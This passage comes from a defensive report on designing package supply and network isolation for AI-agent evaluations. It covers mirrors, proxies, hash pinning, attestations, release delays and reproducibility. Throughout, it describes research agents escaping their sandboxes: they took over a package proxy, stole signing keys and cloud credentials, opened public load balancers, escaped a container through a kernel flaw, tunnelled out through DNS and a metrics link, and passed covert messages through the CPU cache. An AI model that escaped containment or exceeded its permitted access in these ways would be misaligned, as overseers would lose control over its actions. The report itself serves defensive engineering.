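Forlini reports that OpenAI's technical report does not include the prompt its researchers gave the agents, and that the company did not respond to her question about it. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, but a company can change them. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the messages OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. The lack of those messages matters less than it may seem, because the report does quote the note of 12 May and OpenAI published several later messages in a separate post the same day as the report.

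The full prompt is a more important omission. Wijk and colleagues report its main restriction, that agents must use only the assigned vulnerability and would fail if they used another approach, but they don't reproduce the full text. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. After the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Without the original prompt, outsiders can't tell how much of that reduction came from clearer instructions and how much from the other safeguards.

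## How can packages be supplied without opening a way out?

Evaluators can download packages beforehand and have the sandbox install them from a server with no internet connection, so an agent that takes over the server cannot use it to reach the outside. Servers that fetch packages on request offer more choice, but an exploitable flaw in one can give an agent a way out unless a second barrier holds. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research environment, required virtual machines for its sandboxes, and put two layers of network controls around high-risk work. In later tests, one of its agents still reached an outside address through a connection that OpenAI had kept for collecting metrics.

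### No network, with everything in the image

In the most closed design, the evaluator uses a connected machine to build a sandbox image containing every package the task might need, then starts the sandbox without a network. Inspect starts sandboxes without a network when the evaluator supplies no network configuration. Security experts quoted in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) thought that tests of the most capable models may need a fully isolated environment.

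An agent can still attack the container or virtual machine around it, or send hostile output to the harness. The image may also have contained a malicious package since the evaluator built it. The main drawback, which AISI described, is that nobody can fully predict which tools a model will need. Evaluators can run trial attempts, note which installations fail, and add those packages to the next image.

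Cutting off a sandbox's network access has to include blocking lookups of outside host names through DNS, the system that translates host names into addresses. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* describes a research agent that got around its sandbox's restrictions during training by using DNS to communicate with an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused tool-enabled work on its most capable models. A name server that forwards unfamiliar names to the public internet is a kind of proxy, because the agent chooses the text in each lookup and the reply can carry text back. METR's Hawk lets sandboxes contact the cluster's name server by default, so operators of such platforms should check that it answers only for internal names.

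### A snapshot mirror with no upstream connection

OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* recommends serving packages from a snapshot mirror that cannot reach the public registries. OpenHands, which sells a platform for running agents, argues that OpenAI's mistake was to give the sandbox any outbound path, even through a proxy. If an agent compromises a closed mirror, OpenHands writes, "the agent fails — but it does not escape".

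OpenHands suggests running the mirror on Artifactory or Nexus. Both can also work as proxies, so the operator has to turn fetching off. An agent that becomes an administrator, as one did at OpenAI, can turn it back on in the software's settings, so the operator also has to block the mirror's outbound traffic with a firewall that the mirror's accounts cannot control. For a small collection, a plain file server is even safer because it has no accounts, uploads or metadata processing to attack.

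An agent that takes over the mirror can attack any internal system the mirror may contact. It can also send altered packages to other runs. A malicious package in the original copy also remains a danger until someone replaces it.

### A separate fetcher that fills the mirror

A fixed mirror soon lacks a package that an evaluation needs. Evaluators can update the mirror without connecting it to the internet by having a separate machine, the fetcher, download new packages.

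1. An evaluator adds a package to a list.
2. The fetcher downloads the package and its dependencies, then puts them in a holding area for checks.
3. A transfer job copies the approved files to the mirror.
4. The sandbox reads them in its next run.

The sandbox never contacts the fetcher, and the mirror cannot send requests to the fetcher. A malicious package could still attack the fetcher, because resolving a source distribution's dependencies may run the package's code. Operators can reduce this risk by accepting only prebuilt wheels and running the fetcher in a virtual machine that they replace after each batch.

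The list of packages also needs protection. If the operator automatically adds every package that an agent requests and cannot get, the agent could send 10 bits to anyone who can see what the fetcher downloads by choosing one of 1,024 rarely used packages. More seriously, the agent could request a package that someone outside had published for it. A person should therefore approve additions, or a fixed rule should limit them.

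OpenAI now supplies web pages to its models in a similar way. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) that OpenAI saves and indexes a large collection of pages in advance, and that its models practise searching and browsing on that collection. OpenAI says it does this in reinforcement-learning training for all its frontier models. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the change to a series of incidents.

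According to OpenAI's technical report, high-risk workloads may use only a cached internet service, but OpenAI can allow other research workloads to fetch live pages through it, case by case. When the service fetches live pages, it acts as a proxy. If both kinds of workload use the same server, a fault in its fetching code could also give the high-risk ones a way out, so they should have separate servers.

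### A throwaway proxy for each run

An evaluator who needs packages on demand can start a small package proxy with each sandbox, allow the proxy to contact only the registries the task needs, and delete both when the run ends. The sandbox still sends requests to a proxy with an outside connection, so a server-side request forgery vulnerability in the proxy would give the agent the same way out as at OpenAI.

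With throwaway proxies, one agent's discovery no longer helps the others. At OpenAI, agents relied on notes and a stolen signing key that others had left on the shared server. Throwaway proxies would have forced each agent to find the fault alone, and a stolen key would have been useless once its server was gone. But a single strong agent could still get out, and agents that had escaped could communicate through a public website.

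OpenAI already gave each run its own container, and this design gives each run its own package server too. OpenHands, GitLab and JFrog do not recommend it in their responses to the incident. A product as large as Artifactory is a lot of software to start for every run, so the design suits a small proxy for a single package format.

### A shared proxy with an allowlist

The least closed of these designs routes all runs through one proxy, which may contact only the hosts on a list. Wang and colleagues used such a list for ExploitGym. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that people usually judge each listed host by what data could leave through it, and so overlook what else an agent could reach through it (transitive access).

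GitLab, which sells software-development tools, recommends blocking every proxy function that installers don't use, such as administration and token renewal, and allowing the proxy to connect only to the registries it serves. OpenAI's rebuild of 5 and 6 July included the block on unused functions. Restricting the proxy's connections would have mattered more on 8 July, when agents used it to reach a browser project's bug tracker, which is not a package registry.

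Even a short package allowlist cannot prevent attacks that use only what it permits. An operator who uses the proxy to serve models from Hugging Face, for example, has to permit Hugging Face's hosts, which also held datasets related to ExploitGym. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit for a system that enforces permissions on the tool servers agents use. The system added only 0.6 milliseconds on average, but it cannot prevent attacks that stay within the permissions.

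The table compares the designs using the earlier example network, in which a proxy had five destinations: two PyPI hosts, an Ubuntu repository, a storage server and a login server that led to three more systems. Under the table's assumptions, the agent can take over every internal server it reaches, but not the public registries. The table excludes the harness, the host machine and the name server.

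| Design | Systems the agent can reach | Can runs exchange data through the package server? |
|---|---|---|
| No network | 0 | No |
| Snapshot mirror | 1: the mirror | Only if an agent takes over the mirror |
| Mirror filled by a separate fetcher | 1: the mirror | Only if an agent takes over the mirror |
| Throwaway proxy, three public hosts allowed | 4 | No |
| Shared proxy, three public hosts allowed | 4 | Yes |
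| Shared proxy, all five destinations allowed | 9 | Yes |

Removing the storage and login servers from the shared proxy's list cuts the total from 9 to 4 without taking away any packages. The numbers for the proxies also depend on the list being enforced from outside the proxy. If the proxy enforces its own list, an agent that takes over the proxy can ignore the list and reach the whole internet.

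### Storage and credentials

Agents should have read-only access, which means blocking every operation that stores text they choose, including creating folders. With a snapshot mirror, the host machine can make the storage read-only, so even an agent running code on the mirror can't change the files. The agent could still make the mirror send altered copies from memory until someone restarts it. A proxy needs a writable cache, but the operator can prevent agents' accounts from writing to it directly.

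A mirror that holds only public packages may not need a login. If the server needs one, the harness can request a short-lived, read-only credential for each run, so that responders can trace and cut off a single run.

Short-lived credentials work only if the agent cannot get new ones. On 9 July, OpenAI's rebuilt server issued agents anonymous tokens that were valid for a year. Agents later stole the server's signing key. A separate login service can hold the signing key, while the package server holds only a public key for checking signatures. An agent that took over the package server could then read what was on it but could not forge credentials for other servers.

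### Network rules outside the agent's control

A firewall inside the sandbox offers no protection once the agent has administrator rights there. The firewall has to run on a machine the agent does not control, and no credential in the evaluation environment should grant permission to change its rules.

OpenAI's agents showed why the second condition matters. On 19 July, they used stolen cloud credentials to create public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines. This potentially exposed part of OpenAI's container service to the internet. The credentials let the agents add an opening in the network boundary, so in this case they did not need to break through it. OpenAI has since blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers in that environment.

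A second network barrier, outside the sandbox, should surround both the machines that run the evaluation and the package server. OpenAI's network block held even against an agent that controlled the virtual machine around its sandbox, but it let through requests from Artifactory, the package server.

OpenHands writes that the agent moved through OpenAI's systems until it found a machine with internet access, whereas OpenAI writes that Artifactory itself made the outside requests. If OpenAI's account is right, even a perfect firewall around every sandbox would have left the route open.

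### Virtual machines in place of containers

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel must still break the software running the virtual machine to reach the host. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly. AISI's toolkit supports ordinary containers, but AISI offers full virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes the "south" boundary between a sandbox and its host from the "north" boundary between the sandbox and other machines. A virtual machine strengthens only the south boundary, so it does not secure the route that a package proxy opens through the north one.

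The package server should run in a virtual machine too. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape from one of Artifactory's containers to the host machine, then moved through the connected environment. If Artifactory had run in its own virtual machine, they would have needed another flaw to reach the host.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison of five sandbox products gives some idea of how much stronger virtual machines are. They ran 28 checks for host machine details that programs in the sandbox could read, and counted vulnerabilities published in the 24 months to 20 May 2026 that could let an attacker escape to the host or change files on it.

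| Product and type | Host details exposed, of 28 | Escape-class vulnerabilities in its engine | Engine version installed by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, microVM | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days when self-hosted |
| microsandbox, microVM | 0 | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
| Arrakis, microVM | 1 | 1 | Unchanged for at least 471 days |
| gVisor, a kernel substitute that runs as an ordinary program | 2 | 0 | Continuously updated |
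| Daytona, container | 10 | 4 | Current |

The container exposed the most about its host, including the serial numbers of the host's disks. All four published vulnerabilities in the container engine were escape vulnerabilities. The Linux kernel, which containers share with the host, had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities of all kinds in the same period.

Virtual machines are not a guarantee, however. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumed that E2B's engine, Firecracker, had no published escape, but two advisories in 2026 proved them wrong. Neither advisory demonstrated a complete takeover of the host. The zero for microsandbox is weak evidence of safety, because its engine has no documented fuzzing (automated testing with unusual inputs to find faults). Of the five engines, only gVisor has continuous fuzzing with public results.

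A stronger design can lose much of its advantage if updates come late. Arrakis stayed on an old version of its engine while 12 new versions were released, which included fixes for two serious vulnerabilities. Daytona had the weakest isolation, but its default installation included every fix to its container engine from those 24 months. An evaluator should therefore check which engine version a product installs, as well as whether it uses virtual machines.

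### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July, OpenAI cut off outbound traffic and access to Artifactory, and required every workload in its container service to run in a microVM. It also deleted the private links between the container service and the web cache.

In August, OpenAI announced new safeguards and said it had paused training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training runs were still on hold. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach Adds New Safeguards* (2026) adds that OpenAI restored a more restricted way to run code and reviewed each workload before it could resume.

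Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the sandboxing requirement also covers software that an attacker could compromise while it processes a model's output. Artifactory fits this description because agents gained control of it by giving it a package to process. A harness that reads an agent's output also fits.

The technical report describes a ban on high-risk workloads reaching the internet, either directly or through other systems. Network controls operate at both the sandbox and the wider cluster, with separate firewalls and gateways. OpenAI also says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact, and preventing workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

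On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The system now runs a restricted container inside a microVM, with firewalls and identity controls outside the physical server. These outer controls are meant to keep working even if an agent takes over that server. OpenAI could not cut off all outside connections because it still needed some for metrics, logs and identity checks.

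According to 凤凰网, one agent got out through a permitted connection to the metrics service. Researchers had given it full control of the host machine in a copy of the environment, to test only the outer layer. The agent used the connection to reach a login interface that OpenAI had meant to block, then made that interface contact an outside address. Artifactory had forwarded agents' requests in much the same way, so removing the package proxy had not removed this type of weakness. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's agents found gaps in the new barriers.

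Another test put two agents in separate virtual machines with no network and no shared writable files. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) explains that they exchanged messages through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that both machines used. One agent pushed data out of the cache, and the other measured how quickly it could read its own data. In most of these tests, researchers gave the agents hints about the direction or the encoding. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems and now monitors for such communication. Operators can avoid this channel by not running two high-risk sandboxes on the same physical machine at once.

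In November, OpenAI acknowledged that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company now also monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

### How independent are two barriers?

If two network barriers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at the same time 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

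Now suppose that both barriers depend on one component, such as the cloud account that manages their rules. If that component fails 0.5% of the time and takes both barriers with it, the chance of a joint failure is:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0051, or 0.51%

The shared component makes a joint failure about 51 times as likely and causes 98% of all joint failures. Improving anything else barely helps.

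| Arrangement | Chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| Two independent barriers, 1% each | 0.01% |
| The same two with a shared component, 0.5% | 0.51% |
| Shared component, but barriers ten times as reliable | 0.50% |
| Shared component, plus a third barrier that also depends on it | 0.50% |
| Shared component improved to 0.25% | 0.26% |

Small differences in these chances matter when an evaluator starts many runs. If these were the chances for a single run, and the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of 1,200 runs would get through two independent barriers would be about 11%. With the shared component, it would be more than 99%.

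Real failures are less random than this, because an agent searches for the weak component, and once it finds an unknown fault, the same attack may work in every run. The percentages are therefore more useful as a reason to look for anything that two barriers share, as OpenAI's earlier controls shared Artifactory, than as forecasts. The two new layers would share a weakness if one administrator credential could change both, and on 19 July agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud identity service. Giving each layer its own accounts, software and administrators makes a joint failure less likely.

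### Remove every route, add layers, or patch faster?

OpenHands wants evaluators to remove every outbound route, OpenAI relies on several independent controls, and JFrog calls the speed of repair the most important factor in security. OpenHands and JFrog sell products that fit their advice. OpenAI does not sell this environment but has an interest in showing that the environment is safe enough for training to resume.

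If an agent might exploit an unknown vulnerability, OpenHands' advice works best for the package server. The agent could take over a closed mirror but couldn't send requests out through it. The advice is harder to follow for a whole research system, as OpenAI found with metrics and identity checks. OpenHands' firewall advice also allows traffic to approved addresses, and OpenHands says its commercial product runs agents in containers. An agent that escaped its container could use any connection the host machine had, so even this design needs a second barrier.

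OpenAI's layers can tolerate an unknown fault in one layer if the next layer does not share it. The metrics test is a reason for caution because the outer layer failed, although researchers had already given the agent access to the host machine. In a real attack, the agent would first have had to escape the container and the virtual machine. Layers give defenders more time and more chances to notice an attack, but each permitted connection needs as much scrutiny as the package proxy.

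JFrog's approach helps least against an unknown fault, since nobody can repair a fault before learning of it. GitLab, citing OpenAI and Hugging Face, says the agents compromised the proxy within roughly the first half hour of the test, although the proxy's code was not public. JFrog claims a repair time of under two days, but even that would be nearly a hundred times as long. JFrog also says that agents require extra layers of defence, so its position is closer to OpenAI's than its emphasis on speed suggests.

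Fast patching matters more for flaws that are already public. The kernel flaw that agents used on 19 July was public, and they only had to adapt an existing exploit. An evaluator with a closed mirror still has to update the mirror's software, the virtual machines and the firewalls, because each unpatched public flaw may let the agent get past a barrier without finding a new flaw itself.

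## How can an evaluator know that it installs the packages it chose?

An evaluator can record the hash of each package in advance and have the installer reject any file that doesn't match. This is the strongest check against a misused package proxy, because the installer doesn't have to trust the proxy to compare hashes. But a package with a matching hash can still be unsafe, and the evaluator won't have a recorded hash for a package that the agent unexpectedly picks during the run. Signatures, provenance attestations and release delays cover some of these gaps.

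### Exact versions

The simplest precaution is to request one exact version of a package instead of the latest. This keeps out later releases, including malicious ones. The evaluator must still trust the server not to change a package without changing its version number, as the pip documentation's *Repeatable Installs* explains. PyPI enforces that rule for its own files, but a package proxy with a poisoned cache can serve an altered package under the same version number.

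PyPI rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, but someone with a stolen token can still add files to newer releases. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) also advises users not to rely on the limit yet, because a new standard still has to define its exact terms.

### One hash check, worked through

The pip documentation's *Secure installs* recommends SHA-256, a hash function that produces 256-bit hashes, also called digests. Its example is a made-up package, FooProject 1.2, whose digest begins with 2cf24dba. That is the SHA-256 digest of the word "hello", so we can suppose that the whole package file consists of those five letters.

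1. Before the evaluation, the evaluator downloads the file from PyPI on a trusted machine and records 2cf24dba… in a lockfile.
2. The evaluator puts the lockfile in the sandbox image, where the proxy can't change it.
3. During the evaluation, an attacker poisons the proxy's cache. Under the name FooProject 1.2, it now holds "Hello" with a capital H.
4. The installer downloads this file and computes its digest, which begins 185f8db3.
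5. The digests differ, so the installer stops with an error before it unpacks the file or runs any code from it.

To get past this check by trial and error, the attacker would have to try about 2^256 files, or roughly 10^77.

The evaluator has to supply the digest. Pip also compares each file with the hash in its download link, but this guards only against corrupted downloads, since someone who controls the proxy can change both the file and the hash.

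Pip has a strict mode that requires an exact version and a local hash for every package, including all dependencies. It also checks hashes by default when it installs from pylock.toml, a newer standard lockfile format. However, the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to install from a pylock.toml lockfile with pip* warns that pip may then add dependencies the lockfile doesn't list, unless the user forbids this. Pip's command for making these lockfiles is experimental, and the pip documentation's *pip lock* guarantees the result only for the current Python version and platform, so an evaluator should run the command in the sandbox's image.

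### What a matching hash leaves open

Hash checks protect a run from a bad proxy, but they don't restrict the agent. The agent runs the installer, often with full control of its container, so it can turn the checks off.

Lockfiles don't work well for packages that nobody foresaw, because pip's strict mode refuses any package that isn't in the lockfile. Pip 26.2 added an option to check hashes only where the user has supplied them, according to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026), but pip then installs unlisted packages without checking them. An evaluator who uses a snapshot mirror can instead record the hash of every file on it. Recent versions of pip can read these hashes from a separate constraints file in the sandbox image, so the agent can choose any package on the mirror and pip will still check it.

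Source distributions are another gap, because a matching hash doesn't stop their build code from running, and the build may download further tools that the lockfile doesn't mention. The pip documentation advises refusing source distributions altogether. Evaluators who pin their build tools instead should check their settings, because pip stopped applying ordinary constraints files to its isolated build environments in version 26.2. Pip also caches the wheels it builds. When it reuses one in strict mode, it checks the recorded hash of the original source distribution, not a hash of the wheel itself. If several runs can write to the same cache, one could leave an altered wheel for the others.

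Finally, a lockfile made during a compromise like LiteLLM's offers no protection if it already contains the malicious file's hash.

### Container images named by digest

Most of a sandbox's software arrives in its image, before the agent installs anything. Image names usually end in a tag, such as a version number, which the image's owner can move to different content. A digest always identifies the same image because it is the hash of the image's manifest, a short file that lists the hash of every layer. Changing one byte in a layer changes the layer's hash, so the layer no longer matches the manifest and the container software rejects it. A harness that requested CyberGym's image by digest would have rejected the substitute that OpenAI's agents stored under the same name.

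Movable names are also a risk in build systems. PyPI traces the LiteLLM and telnyx compromises to a movable name that both projects used to call the Trivy scanner when they built their releases.

A digest doesn't show whether the image's contents are safe. It also doesn't cover packages that a start-up script downloads when the container starts.

### Signed registry metadata

Signatures let an installer check packages that nobody listed in advance. Debian and Ubuntu sign a file that lists the hashes of their package indexes, and each index contains the hash of every package in it. The installer already has the distribution's public key, so it can check any package, including one that came through an untrusted proxy. ExploitGym's agents could install from both Ubuntu and PyPI, but only the Ubuntu packages had this protection by default, because pip makes no such check unless the user supplies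 hashes.

A registry's signature shows that the registry listed the file. If someone steals a publisher's account, the registry will sign the thief's uploads. The signature on an old index also stays valid, so someone who controls a proxy can keep serving that index to hide security fixes. The Update Framework, a design for signed software updates, counters this with version numbers and expiry dates. Expiry dates are awkward for a snapshot mirror, which deliberately serves an old index.

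The installer must also reject files that have no signature. tl;dr sec's *Thinkst's Package Proxy, OpenAI Daybreak, AI Agents & Canaries* summarises a study by Andrew Nesbitt of about 200 public vulnerabilities and advisories for package managers. He found twenty recurring faults, including an integrity check that passes when the signature is missing.

### Provenance attestations and trusted publishing

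A provenance attestation links a package file to its source code. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* lists what it can contain, including the repository and commit, the build workflow, and the date a public log recorded it. PyPI verifies attestations when a publisher uploads them. For example, PyPI's *pip* page shows attestations for both files of pip 26.3. GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, signed them and PyPI verified them on 2 November 2026. These attestations establish that files with those hashes came from pip's listed publisher. PyPI warns on the same page that it does not audit packages.

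Attestations on PyPI build on trusted publishing, in which a project's build system receives a short-lived token for each upload, so the project has no long-lived token for an attacker to steal. LiteLLM and telnyx both adopted trusted publishing after the March attacks. According to PyPI, trusted publishing also helps users notice when a release did not come through the project's usual workflow.

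Trusted publishing doesn't always replace the old tokens. According to an undated guide from the OpenJS Foundation, packages on npm, the main registry and installer for JavaScript, could still accept uploads with ordinary tokens, and someone who took over an account could switch trusted publishing off. Until September 2026, npm also allowed only one trusted-publishing configuration per package. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) reports that some maintainers kept a long-lived token for releases that this configuration didn't cover.

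An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, showed that a malicious package can have a valid attestation. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers poisoned a cache in the project's build system and extracted a token during a build. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* adds that the packages came through TanStack's own release pipeline and carried valid provenance.

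The attestations were accurate about where the packages were built, but the attackers had gained access to that build pipeline. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, requires builds to be isolated from one another at level 3 but not at level 2. It advises users to insist on a particular builder instead of accepting any valid attestation. Users who followed that advice would reject a package built on an attacker's own machine, but they would probably still have accepted the TanStack packages.

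Evaluators who want to use attestations must check them separately. Neither pip nor uv, a newer Python installer, checks them before installing a package, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*. The security firm Trail of Bits is building a way to add such checks to pip. Meanwhile, pylock.toml can record each package's expected publisher, so a reviewer can see when the publisher changes.

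*Verifies pypi-attestations in a build pipeline*, the page for a tool that checks packages separately from pip, warns that pip may afterwards choose slightly different packages from those the tool verified. An evaluator can prevent this by recording the hash of each verified file and installing only files with those hashes. The mirror server Pulp can copy attestations from PyPI, so a mirror can provide them along with the packages.

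### Builds that can be repeated bit for bit

An attestation requires the evaluator to trust the build system. If a build always produces exactly the same file, someone else can repeat it from the source code and compare hashes, and a compromised build machine will show up as a difference. Debian's reproducible-builds effort works this way, and it records the environment each package was built in so that others can recreate it. Developers also have to remove incidental differences, since even a build time stored in the archive changes its hash.

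The package manager Nix identifies a build by a hash of its inputs, which include the source code, compiler, dependencies and build instructions. It normally blocks network access during the build, except for downloads whose hash was declared in advance. The same inputs can still produce slightly different files, and Nix can check for this by repeating a build and comparing the results.

Repeating a build can't reveal malicious code that was already in the source. In 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression library. Part of it was in the source archive that the project released, so repeating the build from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

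### Release delays

A release delay gives researchers time to find a malicious package before the evaluator installs it. PyPI's guidance after the LiteLLM attack uses a delay of three days as an example. Its figures on malware reports suggest that this is usually enough. In 2025, it handled 66% of reports within 4 hours and 92% within 24 hours, and the slowest took 4 days (PyPI, 2025). These times start when someone reports the package, so the delay must also cover the time before anyone notices the malware.

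Waiting before installing new releases does not stop attacks that take longer than the delay to discover. The first XZ release with the backdoor was public for about five weeks before anyone found the backdoor, so a ten-day delay would not have helped. Delays would also work less well if everyone waited for someone else to find the problem, although researchers can scan new uploads without installing them.

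Since version 26.2, pip also applies its release delay to packages listed in a pylock.toml file. This partly protects an evaluator whose lockfile was made after a malicious release came out, because pip will reject a release that is still too new, such as one published that morning.

The delay depends on accurate upload dates, which the installer gets from its package server. AWS warns that its package service may have no date for older files. Cloudsmith, which sells a package server, lets packages through when the date is missing. An agent that controlled a package proxy could also falsify the dates, so a delay set in the sandbox can't replace hashes that the evaluator recorded outside it.

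### Checking packages at the point of download

An evaluator can apply such rules on a server, where the agent can't change them through the installer's settings. In June 2026, the security company Thinkst released a tool for this that works with pip, uv, npm and Rust's Cargo. *Introducing Package Proxy* (Thinkst, 2026) explains that the installer uses the tool as its index, so the tool receives the installer's package requests. If a package breaks a rule, the tool reports that the package doesn't exist.

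By default, it blocks any release less than ten days old. For PyPI and npm, it also blocks a release uploaded by a weaker method than earlier ones, for example when a project that normally publishes through its build system has a new version uploaded directly. This block doesn't expire after ten days. Operators can add lists of permitted and forbidden packages, and Thinkst itself blocks all npm packages that it hasn't approved.

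Thinkst says the age rule kept out the malicious TanStack packages, and both rules kept out a compromised Bitwarden package. The two rules catch different attacks. For example, the upload check would probably have missed the malicious LiteLLM releases of March, because LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only afterwards. Neither rule examines a package's code. Thinkst says doing so would take minutes to hours, which is too long for a developer waiting for an installation.

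For an evaluation, the tool has the same drawback as any other package proxy. It also runs on the cloud provider Cloudflare, so a sandbox that used it directly would need a route to an outside host. The tool could also have a request forgery flaw, which is one of the twenty recurring faults in package registries that Nesbitt's study lists. Almost every tool he surveyed had at least half of them. An evaluator can use the tool without exposing the sandbox to it by placing it between the public registries and the fetcher that fills a snapshot mirror.

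### What the installers and registries support

The table shows how far the three main installers support these checks. The versions and dates for release delays come from a list by Willison (2026).

| Installer | Hashes | Code that runs during installation | Release delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip | Checked by default with pylock.toml, otherwise optional | Runs source builds unless the user refuses them | Optional since January 2026, in days since April |
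| uv | Included in its lockfile | Runs source builds unless the user refuses them | Optional, in days since December 2025 |
| npm | Lockfile covers packaged archives | Blocks dependencies' install scripts since July 2026 | Optional since February 2026 |

Npm version 12's change to install scripts also blocks packages that compile native code during installation, but GitHub (2026), which runs npm, lets users approve the scripts they need. The change makes npm stricter than pip about install scripts. Pnpm, an alternative JavaScript installer, goes further than npm in delaying new releases. It has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, according to Robert's blog post on npm's changes.

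Attestations are spreading more slowly. When PyPI introduced them in November 2024, just over 5% of its 360 most-downloaded projects published them, according to Sigstore, the signing service behind them. In 2025, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, and 17% of all files uploaded to PyPI included an attestation. Because the 17% covers all uploads, it doesn't show how the share among the most-downloaded projects has changed. An evaluator who accepted only packages with attestations would have had to reject the other 83% of that year's uploads.

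## What does each safeguard cost in reproducible installation?

Most safeguards that block the route out of the sandbox through a package server also make installation more repeatable, because a fixed set of packages changes less. The drawbacks are that the agent can install only the packages in that set, and someone has to maintain it. But builds can break over time if packages aren't fixed. In one large study, 28% of container builds that had worked in 2023 failed less than two years later.

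### Three aims that conflict

An evaluator who wants "reproducible" installation may have any of three aims:

- **The same files every time**, so that two runs differ only in the agent.
- **An installation that still works a year later**, so that a new model can take an old test.
- **An agent free to install what it needs**, so that the score doesn't depend on the designer's guess about tools.

Installing from a lockfile with hashes either produces the same files every time or fails. It fails if one file disappears from the registry, even if a newer version would have worked. An instruction to install the latest version may keep working for years but install different software each time.

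| Safeguard | Same files every time | Still installs after a year | Agent free to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes | Yes, for the listed packages | Only while every file stays available | No, in pip's strict mode |
| Image requested by digest | Yes, for what the image contains | Only while someone keeps the image | No effect on later installations |
| Snapshot mirror | Yes, within one snapshot | Yes, while someone keeps the mirror | Only packages on the mirror |
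| Only versions released by a fixed date | Yes, until the registry removes a file | Only while the files stay available | Yes, but only in old versions |
| Release delay | No | No | Yes, except for the newest releases |
| Approved list of names | No | No | Only packages on the list |

The date limit comes closest to serving all three aims. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a tool that builds environments for old code by making the installer ignore every version released after that code was written. Under such a rule, an agent could choose any package and would get the same version next year. However, the agent would need access to a registry's whole history, usually through a package proxy, and could never install a fix released after the date.

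### How often do software environments stop building?

The best evidence on how often image builds stop working over time comes from *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026). The researchers repeated 5,298 image builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023, each from its Dockerfile, the text recipe for an image. Of these, 3,836 (72%) still worked. Only 43 of the 1,462 failures were due to a missing base image, the existing image on which a recipe builds. The sample excludes builds that used secrets or prepared files outside Docker, so it probably favours simple cases.

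Many of the successful builds contained different software from the old images. Malka and colleagues could compare package lists for 1,096 pairs of old and new images, and only 70 (6%) had identical versions. In half of the pairs, at least 22.6% of packages had changed version, though most changes were small updates.

Saving the image avoids rebuilding it, but only while the saved copy remains accessible. Of 3,620 images that the original builds had uploaded to registries, 2,079 (57%) were no longer accessible.

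Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tested a stricter standard by building images twice in a row and comparing their hashes. Of 2,000 GitHub repositories with a Dockerfile, 1,123 produced an image. The others failed because of build errors, timeouts or inaccessible code, and some may never have worked. Only 30 of the 1,123 produced identical images, and fixing the timestamps made another 209 identical. The remaining differences included system logs, caches and compiled files. When Solarin rebuilt an official image for the Go programming language, two of its five layers differed in size from the published ones, by nine bytes and two bytes. A different hash therefore doesn't always mean different software, but an evaluator who wants the same hash has to store the image instead of the Dockerfile.

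Research code has similar problems. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) covers 19 Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. Two were fully reproducible, 15 were not, and the status of two was unclear. Of the 15, 11 failed because of missing data and four because of package problems. One of those four failed even though it pinned an exact package version, because that version was no longer available to download.

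Successful installation doesn't guarantee that the code runs or gives the same results. *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF* (2025) cites a study in which all declared dependencies installed for 10,388 Python notebooks, but only 1,203 (11.6%) of the notebooks ran without errors. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026), 71.5% of notebooks that had no requirements list ran in automatically built containers, but 238 notebooks (53.7%) were in the lowest category for matching their original outputs.

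Benchmarks that run code also decay. In SWE-bench, agents fix real bugs in open-source projects and are graded by the projects' own tests. Environments for SWE-Gym, a similar collection, took more than 200 hours to prepare by hand. *BeyondSWE* (2026) reports unavailable packages, outdated functions and missing system libraries in old projects. It ran each task's tests five times and discarded tasks with unstable results or incomplete environments. Published benchmarks therefore understate how often old environments fail, because the worst ones are excluded before publication.

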